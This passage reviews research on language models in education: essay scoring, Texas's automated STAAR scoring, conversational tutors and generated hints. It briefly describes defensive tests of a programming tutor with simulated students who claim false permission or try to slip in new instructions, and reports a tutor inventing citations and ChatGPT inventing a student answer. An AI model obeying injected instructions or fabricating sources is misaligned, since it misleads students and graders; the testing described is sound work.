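Fine-tuning a model on scored essays is the obvious way to show it how a group of raters applies its rubric. *From Prompting to Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared this with prompting on essays for IELTS, an English test scored in half-bands from 0 to 9. The study used 9,833 scored essays for training and 495 for testing. The table shows how far, on average, each system's score was from the reference score.

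| System | Average error, in bands |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned (final layers only) | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with preference training and retrieved examples | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned separately on four criteria, with retrieved examples | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompt only | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with two scored examples | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.79 |
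| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt only | 1.20 |

The two best systems are small models from 2019. The test essays averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so a program that gave every essay a 5.5 would be off by about 0.9 bands on average if the scores follow a bell curve. When prompted to score the essays, GPT-4o did only a little better than that, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. Gemini may have scored consistently too low or too high, which would be easy to correct, but the average error doesn't show whether it did.

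Nguyen and colleagues instead rank the four-criteria version of Llama first, because it reached an "accuracy" of 99%. The paper does not define accuracy, but it cannot mean the share of essays that got exactly the right band. If 99% of the scores were exact, the average error could not exceed about 0.09 bands, even if every other score were wrong by the full nine, and the actual figure was 0.62. The average errors are therefore the safer guide. The scores on the four criteria are also weak evidence of how an examiner would judge grammar or vocabulary, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of them and was instructed to make them average out to the known overall band.

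On this evidence, a developer who already has thousands of scored essays for a fixed kind of question should probably train a small model on them. Most developers who use prompting instead do so because they don't have those essays.

### Asking which of two essays is better

People often find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to decide whether one of them deserves a 4. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, tried this with language models. Their method needs no scored essays to produce a ranking:

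1. A model reads two essays and the rubric, explains its reasoning, and picks the better essay or declares a tie. It then judges the same pair in the opposite order. If the two answers conflict, the pair counts as a tie.
2. Software repeats this for 5,000 pairs. Comparing every pair would take too long, since even 200 essays make 19,900 pairs.
3. A small network learns to give each essay a number, *s*, that fits the results. It treats the probability that essay A beats essay B as 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If A has 2.0 and B has 0.5, for example, the probability is about 0.82.
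4. The software stretches these numbers to fit the scoring scale, so the lowest becomes the bottom score and the highest becomes the top.

The researchers tested five models on ASAP and on TOEFL11, a collection of essays by people taking an English test. The table gives average QWK for three of the models.

| Model | ASAP, direct score | ASAP, pairs | TOEFL11, direct score | TOEFL11, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
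| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

These gains are large and reflect more than a better-fitting scale. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores, which does not depend on the scale, rose from 0.59 to 0.73 on ASAP. An eight-billion-parameter model that was almost useless at direct scoring did about as well as GPT-4o when it only had to compare essays. Models trained on scored essays for the same question still did better.

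The models' choices sometimes depended on the order of the essays. When the researchers swapped the two essays, GPT-4o changed its answer on 10% of ASAP pairs and 17% of TOEFL11 pairs, and Mistral 7B changed its answer on 51% of TOEFL11 pairs.

The last step of a ranking method may be more worrying in classrooms than in research, because someone always gets the bottom score.

In a class where everybody writes well, the weakest essay would still get a 1. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that the method assumes the batch covers the whole range of scores. They also point out that a developer cannot measure how well the method works without some human scores.

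### The same prompt on different essays

An average over eight questions can hide large differences between them. When Shibata and Miyamura had GPT-4o score ASAP essays directly, it got a QWK of 0.71 on one question and 0.22 on another. A developer who had tested only the first question would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-4o scored the second.

Advice on how to write the prompt does not transfer well either. Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt, which gave only the name of each quality to score and the scale, with a long one containing the full rubric. These are the QWK results for Llama 3.1 70B, their best model:

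| Essays | What the model scored | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (US students, grades 6 to 10) | One overall score | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE (English learners) | Six separate qualities | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DREsS (English learners) | Three separate qualities | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The full rubric improved scoring on the first collection and worsened it on the other two. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several qualities interfere with each other. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in who wrote the essays and who scored them, so the number of qualities may not fully explain the difference.

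Adding scored examples to the prompt can improve scoring, but not reliably. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, examples raised ChatGPT's agreement with human raters from 0.14 to 0.53. When Mathew and colleagues added two scored essays to their prompt, some models improved on some essay collections and others did not. A developer can only find out whether examples help by testing the prompt on scored answers to the same question.

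A prompted grader also has to read whatever the student wrote, which may include text meant to influence the score.

### Harsh scores for English learners' grammar

The clearest sign of bias in these comparisons is in the scores given to people writing in a second language. On the ELLIPSE essays, Llama 3.1 70B with the short prompt scored grammar 1.04 points lower than the human raters did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was just as large for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, but only 0.12 points for cohesion, meaning how well the parts of the essay connect. Smaller models, and the two open models from OpenAI that Kucia and colleagues tested, gave even lower scores.

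A student who got these scores would think her grammar was far worse than her teachers did. Every ELLIPSE essay came from a learner, so the result doesn't show that the model treats learners worse than native speakers who make the same mistakes. The human raters knew they were reading learners' work and probably made allowances. The prompt didn't say that the writers were learners, so the model may have applied the standard it would use for anyone. To test for unequal treatment, a developer would need essays from both groups on the same question, scored with the same rubric, and would compare the gap between model and human scores in each group.

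### Correcting a constant error with a small scored sample

If a model consistently scores essays about one point too low, the developer can add a point to each score. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such offsets from a small set of human-scored essays before considering fine-tuning.

The published averages make it possible to estimate how much this would help. For grammar on ELLIPSE, removing the 1.04-point offset alone would raise the QWK from 0.20 to about 0.49. This is a big improvement from one addition, but agreement would still be only moderate because the model also ranks some essays differently from the human raters.

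The size of the sample depends on how much the gap between model and human varies from essay to essay. If the gaps have a standard deviation of *s*, then the average gap in a sample of *n* essays has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × *s* / √*n*. Suppose *s* is 0.8 points and the developer wants to know the offset to within 0.2 points:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.2)² = 7.84² ≈ 61.5

So 62 scored essays would be enough. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would take four times as many, or 246.

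Kucia and colleagues report much smaller numbers. For most combinations of model and quality on ELLIPSE, five essays, the smallest sample they tried, were enough to detect an offset. But detecting that a model is too harsh takes fewer essays than measuring how harsh it is. With five essays and the same standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error would be at least 0.7 points, which is too wide for a useful correction. The full-rubric prompt on ASAP 2.0 had an average offset of only 0.05 points, which few developers would need to correct. Detecting it took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

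Applying the same correction to every score can create a new unfairness. Suppose a model scores English learners one point too low and everyone else correctly, and a quarter of the class are English learners. The average offset is a quarter of a point. If the developer adds 0.25 to every score, the English learners' scores are still 0.75 points too low and the other students' are now 0.25 too high. To catch this, a developer has to estimate the offset in each group. Measuring the difference between two groups to within 0.2 points would take about 123 scored essays from each, with the same standard deviation.

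Adding a constant also doesn't correct a model that rarely gives very low or very high scores. Its errors on weak and strong essays may cancel out, leaving the average offset close to zero even though the best writers still lose a point. Stretching the scores as well as shifting them can help, but the sample must include enough very weak and very strong essays, which are usually the rarest.

### How Texas scores written answers

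Texas is the largest case here, and it uses the older method. Millions of children take the state's STAAR test each year. Since December 2023, an automated engine has given the first score to nearly all written answers in English. People score all the answers on the Spanish version.

In spring 2024 the reading tests had 24 questions of this kind, with a separate model for each. Sixteen were short questions worth one or two points. The other eight were essays, which raters score from 0 to 3 for ideas and from 0 to 2 for conventions. The scores from two readings of each essay are added, so the reported scales run from 0 to 6 for ideas and from 0 to 4 for conventions.

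The contractors, Cambium Assessment and Pearson, first trained the models on human-scored answers from earlier trials of the questions. During the test, people scored a random tenth of the new answers. Cambium retrained all the models on part of this sample and then rescored everything. The retraining and its checks used about 232,000 human-scored answers. The number per question ranged from 2,515 for one essay question to 23,129 for one short question. The models alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers.

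People scored the rest, and their scores replaced the engine's. Besides the random tenth, they got answers with unusual features, such as many words that were not in the engine's training data, and answers the engine had scored with low confidence. Low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023).

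In 2024, simple rules gave zeros to about 10% of the essays without either kind of scoring, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or because the student had copied at least 80% of the text from the test. The same rules gave a zero to any answer of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish, about 0.1% of the total.

State officials have insisted that the engine is different from generative AI, explaining in The Texas Tribune (2024) that it does not "learn" from one response to the next. This is true, but it is also true of a chatbot, whose parameters stay fixed while it scores essays. The more useful difference is that the Texas engine learned to score each question from thousands of human scores and can only produce a score, whereas a prompted model can write text and may have been given no scored answers. Results from Texas are therefore evidence about trained engines and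 do not show how well a prompted model would do the same job.

The engine did well by the usual measures. On the short questions in the random sample, it gave the same score as the human raters 87% of the time, while pairs of human raters agreed 85% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the engine because part of the sample had also served as its training data, and an expert had settled some of the human scores used to check it, whereas the 85% figure compares two unassisted readings. On essays, the QWK was between 0.81 and 0.92, but the engine matched the exact human total only 49% to 61% of the time. The agency also compared results by sex, race, family income and whether students were still learning English, and concluded that the scoring was fair.

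### What "within one point" means

One vendor claims 98.3% agreement within one point on Texas responses. Whether this is impressive depends entirely on the score range.

On a one-point question, the only scores are 0 and 1, so scoring by coin toss would reach 100% agreement within one point. On a two-point question, a program could also reach 100% by giving every student a 1 without reading the answers.

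The state's engine gives a fairer comparison for the two-point questions. The Texas Education Agency does not report how often it missed by two points, but the rate can be worked out from the agency's other figures. On one fourth-grade question, the engine disagreed with the human score on 27.6% of answers, and the QWK and the spread of the scores give an average squared gap of about 0.296. If every miss had been by one point, that average would have been 0.276. Each two-point miss counts as 4 instead of 1, so dividing the extra 0.020 by 3 shows that about 0.7% of answers were two points out. The engine was therefore within one point of the human score on about 99.3% of answers, even though it disagreed with that score on more than a quarter of them. The same calculation gives 99% or more for every two-point question on the test.

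A figure of 98.3% would be a strong result for the essay totals. The state's engine came within one point of the human total for ideas, which is scored from 0 to 6, on 87% to 93% of essays. A buyer should ask the vendor for exact agreement and QWK on each type of question, and for the same figures for two human raters.

### The rise in rescoring requests

Texas school districts can ask for a person to rescore a written answer, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. Requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026. The engine had given 58% of the original scores in those cases, and people had given the other 42%.

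These percentages alone are not enough to compare computers with people, because they leave out how many of the requests concerned each kind of score. In 2024, people gave the final score to only 28% of answers, but their scores accounted for 42% of the corrections. The table shows what share of requests would have succeeded under three assumptions, if each request covered one score.

| Share of requests about engine scores | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
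|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The engine looks worse in the first row and better in the last, with the same 13,300 corrections.

Even the true split would not give an error rate for either. Districts choose which answers to send, and they have good reason to pick students whose scores seem too low. The answers that people scored first include borderline ones that the engine passed to them, and a second reader is especially likely to disagree about those. Some scores would also change even if nobody had made a clear mistake. On the two-point questions in 2024, two human raters gave the same score between 68% and 84% of the time. If their disagreements split evenly between higher and lower scores, a new reader would raise between 8% and 16% of scores picked at random.

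Rescoring requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, but that is not evidence that scoring got worse. Corrections doubled over the same period, so the share of requests that succeeded fell from roughly 31% to 21%. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase in requests to superintendents hearing about the process from one another and from the press. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in 2026, and fewer than 0.5% of all written answers changed score, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's story. The 0.5% figure is not an error rate, because nobody requested a review of the great majority of answers.

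In a separate correction in September 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit for very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, after an annual review by content experts. The engine had scored none of these answers, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*.

The state estimates that scoring every essay by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, require four to five times as many scorers, and delay results. The random tenth of answers is much better evidence of what students lose under automated scoring than the rescoring requests, which people make when a score looks wrong. If two people scored each answer in the random tenth without seeing the engine's score, and an expert settled their disagreements, the state could publish error rates for the engine and for a single human rater, by question and by student group.

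## AutoTutor and its successors: from scripted dialogue to generated dialogue

A conversational tutor assesses a student's partial answer, gives a reply meant to improve it, and assesses the next attempt, often dozens of times for a single question, whereas an essay scorer assesses a finished piece of writing once. Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis began developing one such tutor, AutoTutor, in the 1990s. It worked long before language models could write usable dialogue because people had written nearly all of its lines in advance.

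### How AutoTutor holds a conversation

AutoTutor asks questions that take about three to seven sentences to answer properly. The author splits the ideal answer into expectations, the separate points a student should make, and lists the misconceptions students are likely to have. Graesser's group copied this approach from human tutors, after videotaping more than 100 hours of ordinary tutoring and finding that most tutors steer students towards an answer the tutor already has in mind and correct the errors they expect.

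After each reply, the program measures how closely the student's words match each expectation. It uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that turns a text into a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear in the same documents. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(E, S) = (E · S) / (|E| × |S|)

E is the expectation and S is what the student has said. Suppose each list has only two numbers, (3, 4) for the expectation and (5, 0) for the student. The cosine is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. An expectation counts as covered once the cosine reaches a threshold, which the developers set between 0.40 and 0.85 in different versions. This answer would therefore pass in a version with a lower threshold and fail in one with a higher threshold. The program tries every combination of the student's statements so far and keeps the best match, so a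 student can build up a point over several turns.

If the student's first answer lacks detail, AutoTutor usually starts with a "pump", such as "What else?" For a point that is still missing, one version of the program then gives a hint, then a sentence with one word left out for the student to fill in, and then an assertion that states the point. (AutoTutor's developers call the sentence with the gap a "prompt", which is unrelated to prompting a language model.) The program can go through this cycle twice, and stops as soon as the student's words match the missing point. A whole question usually takes 30 to 100 student and tutor turns in total.

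### What one physics question required

In one conversation from AutoTutor's logs, a student answered a physics question about why passengers often hurt their necks when another car hits theirs from behind and the seats have no headrests. The student first said that the passenger accelerates backward while the car moves forward. When AutoTutor asked for more, the student added that the force on the passenger is opposite to the force on the car. AutoTutor called this correct and asked, as a hint, what inside the neck would be damaged. The student suggested the spine, so AutoTutor gave a sentence to complete that ended with "ligaments and", and the student supplied "muscles".

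AutoTutor was wrong to accept the second answer, because the seat pushes the passenger forward, in the same direction as the car. Latent semantic analysis ignores word order, so a wrong statement can pass if it contains the right words. Tutoring software was accepting wrong steps well before developers used AI to generate its dialogue.

An author had to prepare all of this for the one question:

| Material | In the headrest question |
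|---|---|
| Ideal answer | A full explanation of the injury |
| Expectations | For example, that the force of the impact gives the car a large forward acceleration |
| Hints, with the right reply to each | The question about damage inside the neck |
| Sentences with a gap, with the missing words | One for each important word in an expectation: force, impact, car, large, forward, acceleration |
| Assertions | The tutor's own statement of each point |
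| Misconceptions, with corrections | For example, that the crash pushes the passenger backward |
| Keywords and synonyms | Other words a student might use |
| Summary | A closing explanation |
| Speech and gesture codes | Instructions for the animated character that speaks the lines |

If a question has five expectations, and each needs two hints, six fill-in-the-blank sentences and one assertion, the author writes 45 tutor lines and 40 expected replies before starting on the misconceptions.

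The effort did produce learning gains. In three experiments on computer literacy, students who used AutoTutor scored 0.15 to 0.46 standard deviations higher on reasoning questions than students who read textbook material. The two groups scored almost the same on shallow multiple-choice questions.

### Ruffle&Riley: a model writes the script and runs the lesson

With *Ruffle&Riley*, the learner teaches a simulated student called Ruffle, while a simulated professor called Riley helps and corrects. GPT-4 prepares the script:

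1. It writes review questions from the text of a lesson.
2. It writes a solution to each question.
3. It splits each solution into expectations.
4. Software combines the questions and expectations into a short script, which a teacher can edit.

One question for a biology lesson was what "form follows function" means in cells. The script listed two points to cover: that the structure of a cell's parts supports their jobs, and that pancreas cells, for example, have many ribosomes because they make digestive enzymes. It had no hints, no fill-in-the-blank sentences and no list of misconceptions.

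During the lesson, GPT-4 plays both characters. Ruffle's prompt contains the script and a description of how such a conversation should go, and Riley's contains the lesson text. The system has no similarity threshold and keeps no separate record of progress, so GPT-4 has to infer from the chat log which points the learner has covered.

The developers tested Ruffle&Riley on adults recruited online in two studies, each completed by 100 people. After they excluded people who had failed attention checks or might have looked up answers, 58 remained in the first study. Ruffle&Riley users averaged 5.19 out of 7 on a mostly factual test, and people who only read the lesson averaged 5.07. The difference was not significant, but with four small groups the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Users rated Ruffle&Riley as more helpful than two simpler question-and-answer chatbots.

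The fuller *Ruffle&Riley* paper describes a second study, for which the developers wrote questions that needed deeper understanding, the kind on which AutoTutor had done best. The 34 remaining users gained 1.94 points out of 6 and the 38 readers gained 2.16, again with no significant difference. The conversation took about 21 minutes and the reading 5.5. A coherent conversation was clearly not enough to produce larger gains than reading here, though one session on a 640-word text provides little evidence about a full course.

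### MWPTutor: fixed teaching moves, generated wording

Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan (2024), in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models*, gave the model much less freedom. Their MWPTutor, for mathematical word problems, is a state machine: a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Each state combines a step of the solution with a teaching move. Suppose someone buys coats for $200 and $250, sells both at a 20% profit, and the student has to find the total profit. MWPTutor works like this:

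1. The developer supplies the problem and its answer, $90. GPT-4 writes several solutions with one calculation per step. One solution adds the prices and takes 20% of $450, and another adds the separate profits of $40 and $50. Software discards solutions with wrong arithmetic or a wrong final answer, and arranges the rest in a tree.
2. Software compares the student's failed attempt with the tree to find the first wrong step.
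3. The tutor asks what the next step should be. This line is always the same.
4. If the student cannot propose the step or gets it wrong, GPT-4 writes a hint in the form of a question. Software rejects any hint that contains the result or a word such as "add" or "multiply", and GPT-4 tries again.
5. If the student is still stuck, GPT-4 describes the calculation in words, again without the result.
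6. If that fails too, the tutor states the result and moves on to the next step.

In one version, GPT-4 writes the lines before the lesson, so a teacher can read them all. In the live version, it writes them during the conversation and can respond to what the student has just said. The live version can also describe a calculation up to three times before giving the result. If the student can at least repeat an answer, a problem with *S* steps takes at most 2 + 4*S* exchanges with prepared lines and 2 + 6*S* live. For a two-step problem, the limits are 10 and 14.

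In January 2024, the researchers compared MWPTutor with GPT-4, which they had instructed in a single prompt to tutor without revealing the answer. Another language model played the student. All the tutors did almost perfectly on 180 easy problems. The table shows their results on 45 harder ones.

| Tutor | Student reached the answer | Tutor gave it away first | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 82% | 0% | 0.82 |
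| MWPTutor, live GPT-4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| MWPTutor, lines prepared by GPT-4 | 96% | 11% | 0.90 |
| MWPTutor, lines prepared by a Llama-based model | 91% | 33% | 0.71 |

With *S* now standing for the success rate and *T* for the rate of giving the answer away, the combined score is the harmonic mean of *S* and *S* − *T*:

score = 2*S*(*S* − *T*) / (2*S* − *T*)

The state machine helped considerably, although the gap between 82% and 100% is only eight problems. A simulated student also keeps responding when the teaching is bad. Human evaluators found that almost a third of the prepared hints, and 12 of the 88 live ones, were redundant given what the student had just said. After reading the conversations, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues decided that neither MWPTutor nor plain GPT-4 was good enough to try on real students.

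The three systems divide the work differently:

| Task | AutoTutor | Ruffle&Riley | MWPTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the points or steps | Author | GPT-4, from the lesson | GPT-4, from the problem and its answer |
| Anticipate misconceptions | Author | Nobody; GPT-4 responds as they arise | Nobody |
| Write hints | Author | GPT-4, live | GPT-4, with software checks |
| Choose the next teaching move | Developers' rules | GPT-4 | Developers' rules |
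| Judge the student's reply | Word similarity | GPT-4 | Number matching, plus GPT-4 in the live version |

### The argument for using models behind the scenes

Nye, Mee and Core (2023), in *Generative Large Language Models for Dialog-Based Tutoring*, argued that developers were rushing to use the models for the wrong job, talking directly with students. A good tutor leads the conversation, asks more questions than she answers, and knows how students tend to go wrong. A chatbot mostly answers questions, and its training text includes few examples of good tutoring. They were most worried that a model that makes a mistake tends to go on to justify it, so the student gets a well-argued misconception. If an author reviews the text first, she loses some time correcting the mistake, but students don't see it.

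Nye and colleagues thought models were better suited to drafting lessons for people to correct and to judging short answers, including detecting misconceptions. Their AutoTutor-style system, OpenTutor, started at 65% to 80% accuracy on student answers. To reach about 85%, it typically needed 20 to 25 students to finish a lesson and an instructor to grade their answers. When the researchers put the expected points and up to 15 graded answers into a prompt, ChatGPT generally reached an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.9, and more examples helped. These early trials used 20 answers per lesson. ChatGPT once invented a student answer and graded it. In another trial, changing the label on one example cut recall by more than 0.3. The researchers concluded that other software must check the model's output before a student sees it.

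They offered the paper as a reference point for two or three years later, and that time has now passed. Their concern about factual errors now matters much less in school mathematics, where *REAT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models get nearly everything right. Developers also run live conversations with learners. *SingaKids* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor that talks with young children about pictures in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In a trial with 35 first- and second-graders, it gave hints more often to weaker pupils (12% of its remarks) than to stronger ones (5%). But the children needed their parents' guidance, and some quit when they kept getting stuck.

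REAT reuses advice from past lessons. GPT-5 reviews old tutoring conversations, rewrites weak replies and stores the teaching idea without the original problem's numbers. When a student has a similar difficulty, software adds the stored advice to the tutor's prompt. With DeepSeek-v3 as the tutor, the average score rose from 89.7 to 93.3 out of 100. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, it rose from 80.6 to 82.8, while fine-tuning barely changed the score. The students were simulated, and the scoring system was based on the same GPT-5 reviewers that selected the advice, so part of the gain may only reflect a closer match to what the scoring system rewards.

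Nye and colleagues now look too cautious about live generation, but their case for outside checks has held up well. None of these newer systems has shown that students learn more from generated dialogue than from a good hand-written script.

### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting right ones

When a tutor accepts a wrong step, the student builds the rest of the solution on it. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of fairness in tutoring models, counts an error as missed if the tutor ignores it, accepts it or reasons from it. Asking the student to go through the steps again doesn't count as noticing the error, because a tutor could ask that whether the answer was right or wrong.

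In the MWPTutor experiment, plain GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong final answer even though its prompt contained the right one. Ruffle&Riley more often accepted vague answers. For example, a learner could mention cellular respiration without saying what goes in or comes out, and the conversation would move on. The later GPT-4o also accepted some failing programs in the web-development course described earlier.

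The opposite error, rejecting correct work, can make a student abandon a sound method. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of generated feedback on 38 statistics exam tasks, found 137 faulty pieces of feedback on wrong answers and 30 on right ones. Some of the 30 rejected a correct answer. In several cases, the exam had given students an intermediate value to use, and the model marked answers based on it as wrong. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), a study of young learners using the block-based programming language Scratch, reports cases where Gemini pointed to the wrong part of a program, including a "move 10 steps" block that was already correct.

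A stricter program can accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. The version of MWPTutor with prepared lines looks for the right number in the student's reply, so it almost never accepts a wrong answer, though it once accepted −40 for 40 when the question left the sign unclear. But it ignores everything except the numbers, so it can reject a correct explanation in words. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), a common compromise is to have a model check the solution or classify the error before it writes a reply.

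### Giving the answer away

Tutoring models can usually produce the answer, and a frustrated student will ask for it. Withholding it matters because, in a randomized school study, students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but worse on a later exam taken without it. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) describes a programming tutor he built for two university data structures courses. The model in this tutor does not control how much help students get.

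Pisan divides help into eight levels, from encouragement to a complete solution. Before each reply, ordinary code sets the highest level allowed, using records of what the student has mastered and whether an exam is in progress. This code never reads the student's messages, so nothing a student writes can raise the limit. A language model writes the reply, and a detector that uses no model removes any solution code it recognises. A second model checks risky replies against the limit and can require a rewrite.

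To test this, Pisan wrote four simulated students: one who is really stuck, one who keeps demanding code, one who claims a teaching assistant gave permission, and one who tries to slip the model new instructions. A stronger model audited the replies.

| Test run | Honest requests where the checker ordered a rewrite | Replies within the limit under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 54% reported, about 77% after correction |
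| 2 | 43% | 96% |
| 3 | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

The 54% was partly due to a fault in the test. The auditor could not see the course materials behind a reply, so it treated legitimate citations as unsupported. The real failures were that the tutor gave out fragments of code that the detector missed, and that an instruction to base every claim about the course on retrieved material led it to invent citations when there was nothing relevant to cite. After Pisan fixed those failures, the tutor still named the exact bug in plain English, which gives the answer away without any code.

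The final score is encouraging, but each run had only about two dozen turns. A tutor that passes 24 out of 24 independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 12%, since a tutor with that rate would pass all 24 about 5% of the time. Pisan also fixed the system using the same scripted students that produced the final score, so new students may well find other ways around it. He presents the result as a test of compliance and has not yet measured learning.

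### Losing the plan

AutoTutor keeps a list of the points not yet covered, so it can't miss one, while Ruffle&Riley relies on GPT-4 to keep track. In the second study, all 31 people who finished the lesson got through the four questions, but seven conversations skipped one or two of the 12 expected points. That is between 7 and 14 omissions out of 372, or 2% to 4%. In nine conversations, Ruffle asked for similar information more than once, often after a learner had covered several points in one long answer.

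Long conversations can go wrong more severely. On one problem, plain GPT-4 sent 29 messages without getting the simulated student to the answer, while MWPTutor needed six turns. On another, GPT-4 rejected a correct equation and then strayed from the problem until the conversation reached its 60-utterance limit.

These counts come from GPT-4, and comparable ones for current models are hard to find. The best recent evidence is indirect. Before REAT had any stored advice, its tutor scored 84.5% on complete conversations and 84.1% on individual turns, so its teaching did not seem to get worse over a whole problem. But a tutor with a good average can still skip a point, so a developer has to check complete transcripts against the list of points the lesson should cover.

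### What developers write now

Instead of a set of hints for every question, Pisan's tutor has a main prompt of about 160,000 characters that draws on several hundred of the instructor's lecture transcripts. The system also has 136 linked learning goals, more than 500 automatic tests of its code, and the scripted students. Most of this work serves a whole course, whereas AutoTutor needed a new script for each question. A round of test conversations costs less than a dollar, so a developer can afford to repeat it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

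Some projects also need new data. SingaKids has to recognise children's speech, so its developers gathered 1,000 hours of recordings in Malay and 2,800 in Tamil to fine-tune the speech recogniser. Its word error rate on children's Malay fell from 20.3% to 5.1%. GPT-4 also generated sample dialogues to train the tutor's smaller language model.

Some of the work has also moved from subject experts to programmers. AutoTutor had an authoring tool that let subject experts write scripts themselves, and a teacher can still edit Ruffle&Riley's list of questions and expected points, but control rules, detectors and automated conversation tests require a programmer. Corrections can also have wider effects. An AutoTutor author could rewrite a bad hint without changing anything else, but a change to a shared prompt can affect every conversation, as Pisan found when his rule about sources produced invented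 citations.

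## Generated hints and lessons: the OATutor experiments and Alpha School

Hints and lessons can be checked before students see them, unlike a tutor's live replies, which arrive within seconds. This should make writing them a safer task for a language model than live tutoring, as long as someone does the checking. In an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, one student checked all the generated hints in under an hour. Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, uses generated lessons daily, but the amount of checking they receive is disputed.

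### ChatGPT's hints against human hints

OATutor is an open-source tutoring system from Berkeley. Its questions come from free textbooks, and undergraduates with tutoring experience wrote its hints. Some hints are plain text, and others, called scaffolds, ask the student a smaller question that leads toward the answer. Editors then check everything. In simple systems like this, entering one question and writing its hints takes 11 to 25 minutes, and a full textbook can take one employee a year.

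Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, replaced the tutor-written hints with text from ChatGPT 3.5 (15 December 2022 version). They prompted ChatGPT with only the question and used the worked solution it returned as the hint.

*Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023) reports their pilot with 77 people, in which the human hints did better. But many people in the ChatGPT group had scored close to full marks before they saw any hints, so they had little left to learn. For the larger study, the researchers recruited adults between February and May 2023 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 394 who signed up, 274 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four topics and one of three kinds of help. Participants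 took a three-question test, worked through five practice questions, and took the same test again. The group without hints still learned whether each answer was right, and could reveal the correct one to move on.

The table shows the average gain between the two tests, in percentage points.

| Topic | No hints | Human hints | ChatGPT hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 22.7 | 20.5 | 29.5 |
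| Intermediate algebra | −4.0 | 5.8 | 9.5 |
| College algebra | −7.4 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Statistics | −7.6 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| All participants | 1.9 | 11.6 | 17.0 |

ChatGPT's hints clearly beat no hints (p = 0.011). The human hints' advantage over no hints narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.087), and the difference between the two kinds of hint could easily be chance (p = 0.416). "Equivalent" in the title is a little strong, because a study with fewer than 100 people per group can miss a moderate difference.

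ChatGPT's apparent lead over the human hints is also smaller than it looks. In all four topics, the people who got ChatGPT's hints had started with lower scores than those who got human hints, so they had more room to improve. If each topic counts equally, the two groups finished almost level, at 62.0% and 61.7%, compared with 54.4% for people without hints. Roughly matching the human hints is still impressive for a model that had received no instructions about teaching.

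The study covered one session, which lasted about eight minutes for participants given hints, and the final test repeated questions that participants had just seen. The participants were crowdworkers with a median age between 36 and 40. Pardos and Bhandari cite research in which crowdworkers' results matched those of ordinary students, but a test on new questions some weeks later would be better evidence of what a school could expect.

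### A third of the hints were wrong

The researchers removed all the wrong hints before participants could see them. Six undergraduates from the OATutor team judged the hints separately, agreed closely with one another, and rejected 32% on average. The rejection rate ranged from 25% in elementary algebra to 47% in intermediate algebra. Every rejected hint had both a wrong answer and wrong working. None had spelling or grammar mistakes, so skimming for sloppy writing would not have caught them.

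When a hint failed, the researchers dropped the whole question from the study. If a topic had fewer than eight questions left, they switched to another topic in the same textbook. The learning gains therefore come from correct hints on questions that ChatGPT could answer, but a developer who has to cover a whole textbook cannot drop the remaining third of the questions.

Pardos and Bhandari put the time for ChatGPT's hints at a twentieth of the time for human ones. That figure compares the 37.6 seconds it took to check a hint with the minutes it takes to write one, and it leaves out the cost of replacing the failures. For 100 questions, the fuller sum looks like this:

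- Writing everything by hand, at 11 to 25 minutes per question, takes 18.3 to 41.7 hours.
- Checking 100 generated hints takes about 1 hour.
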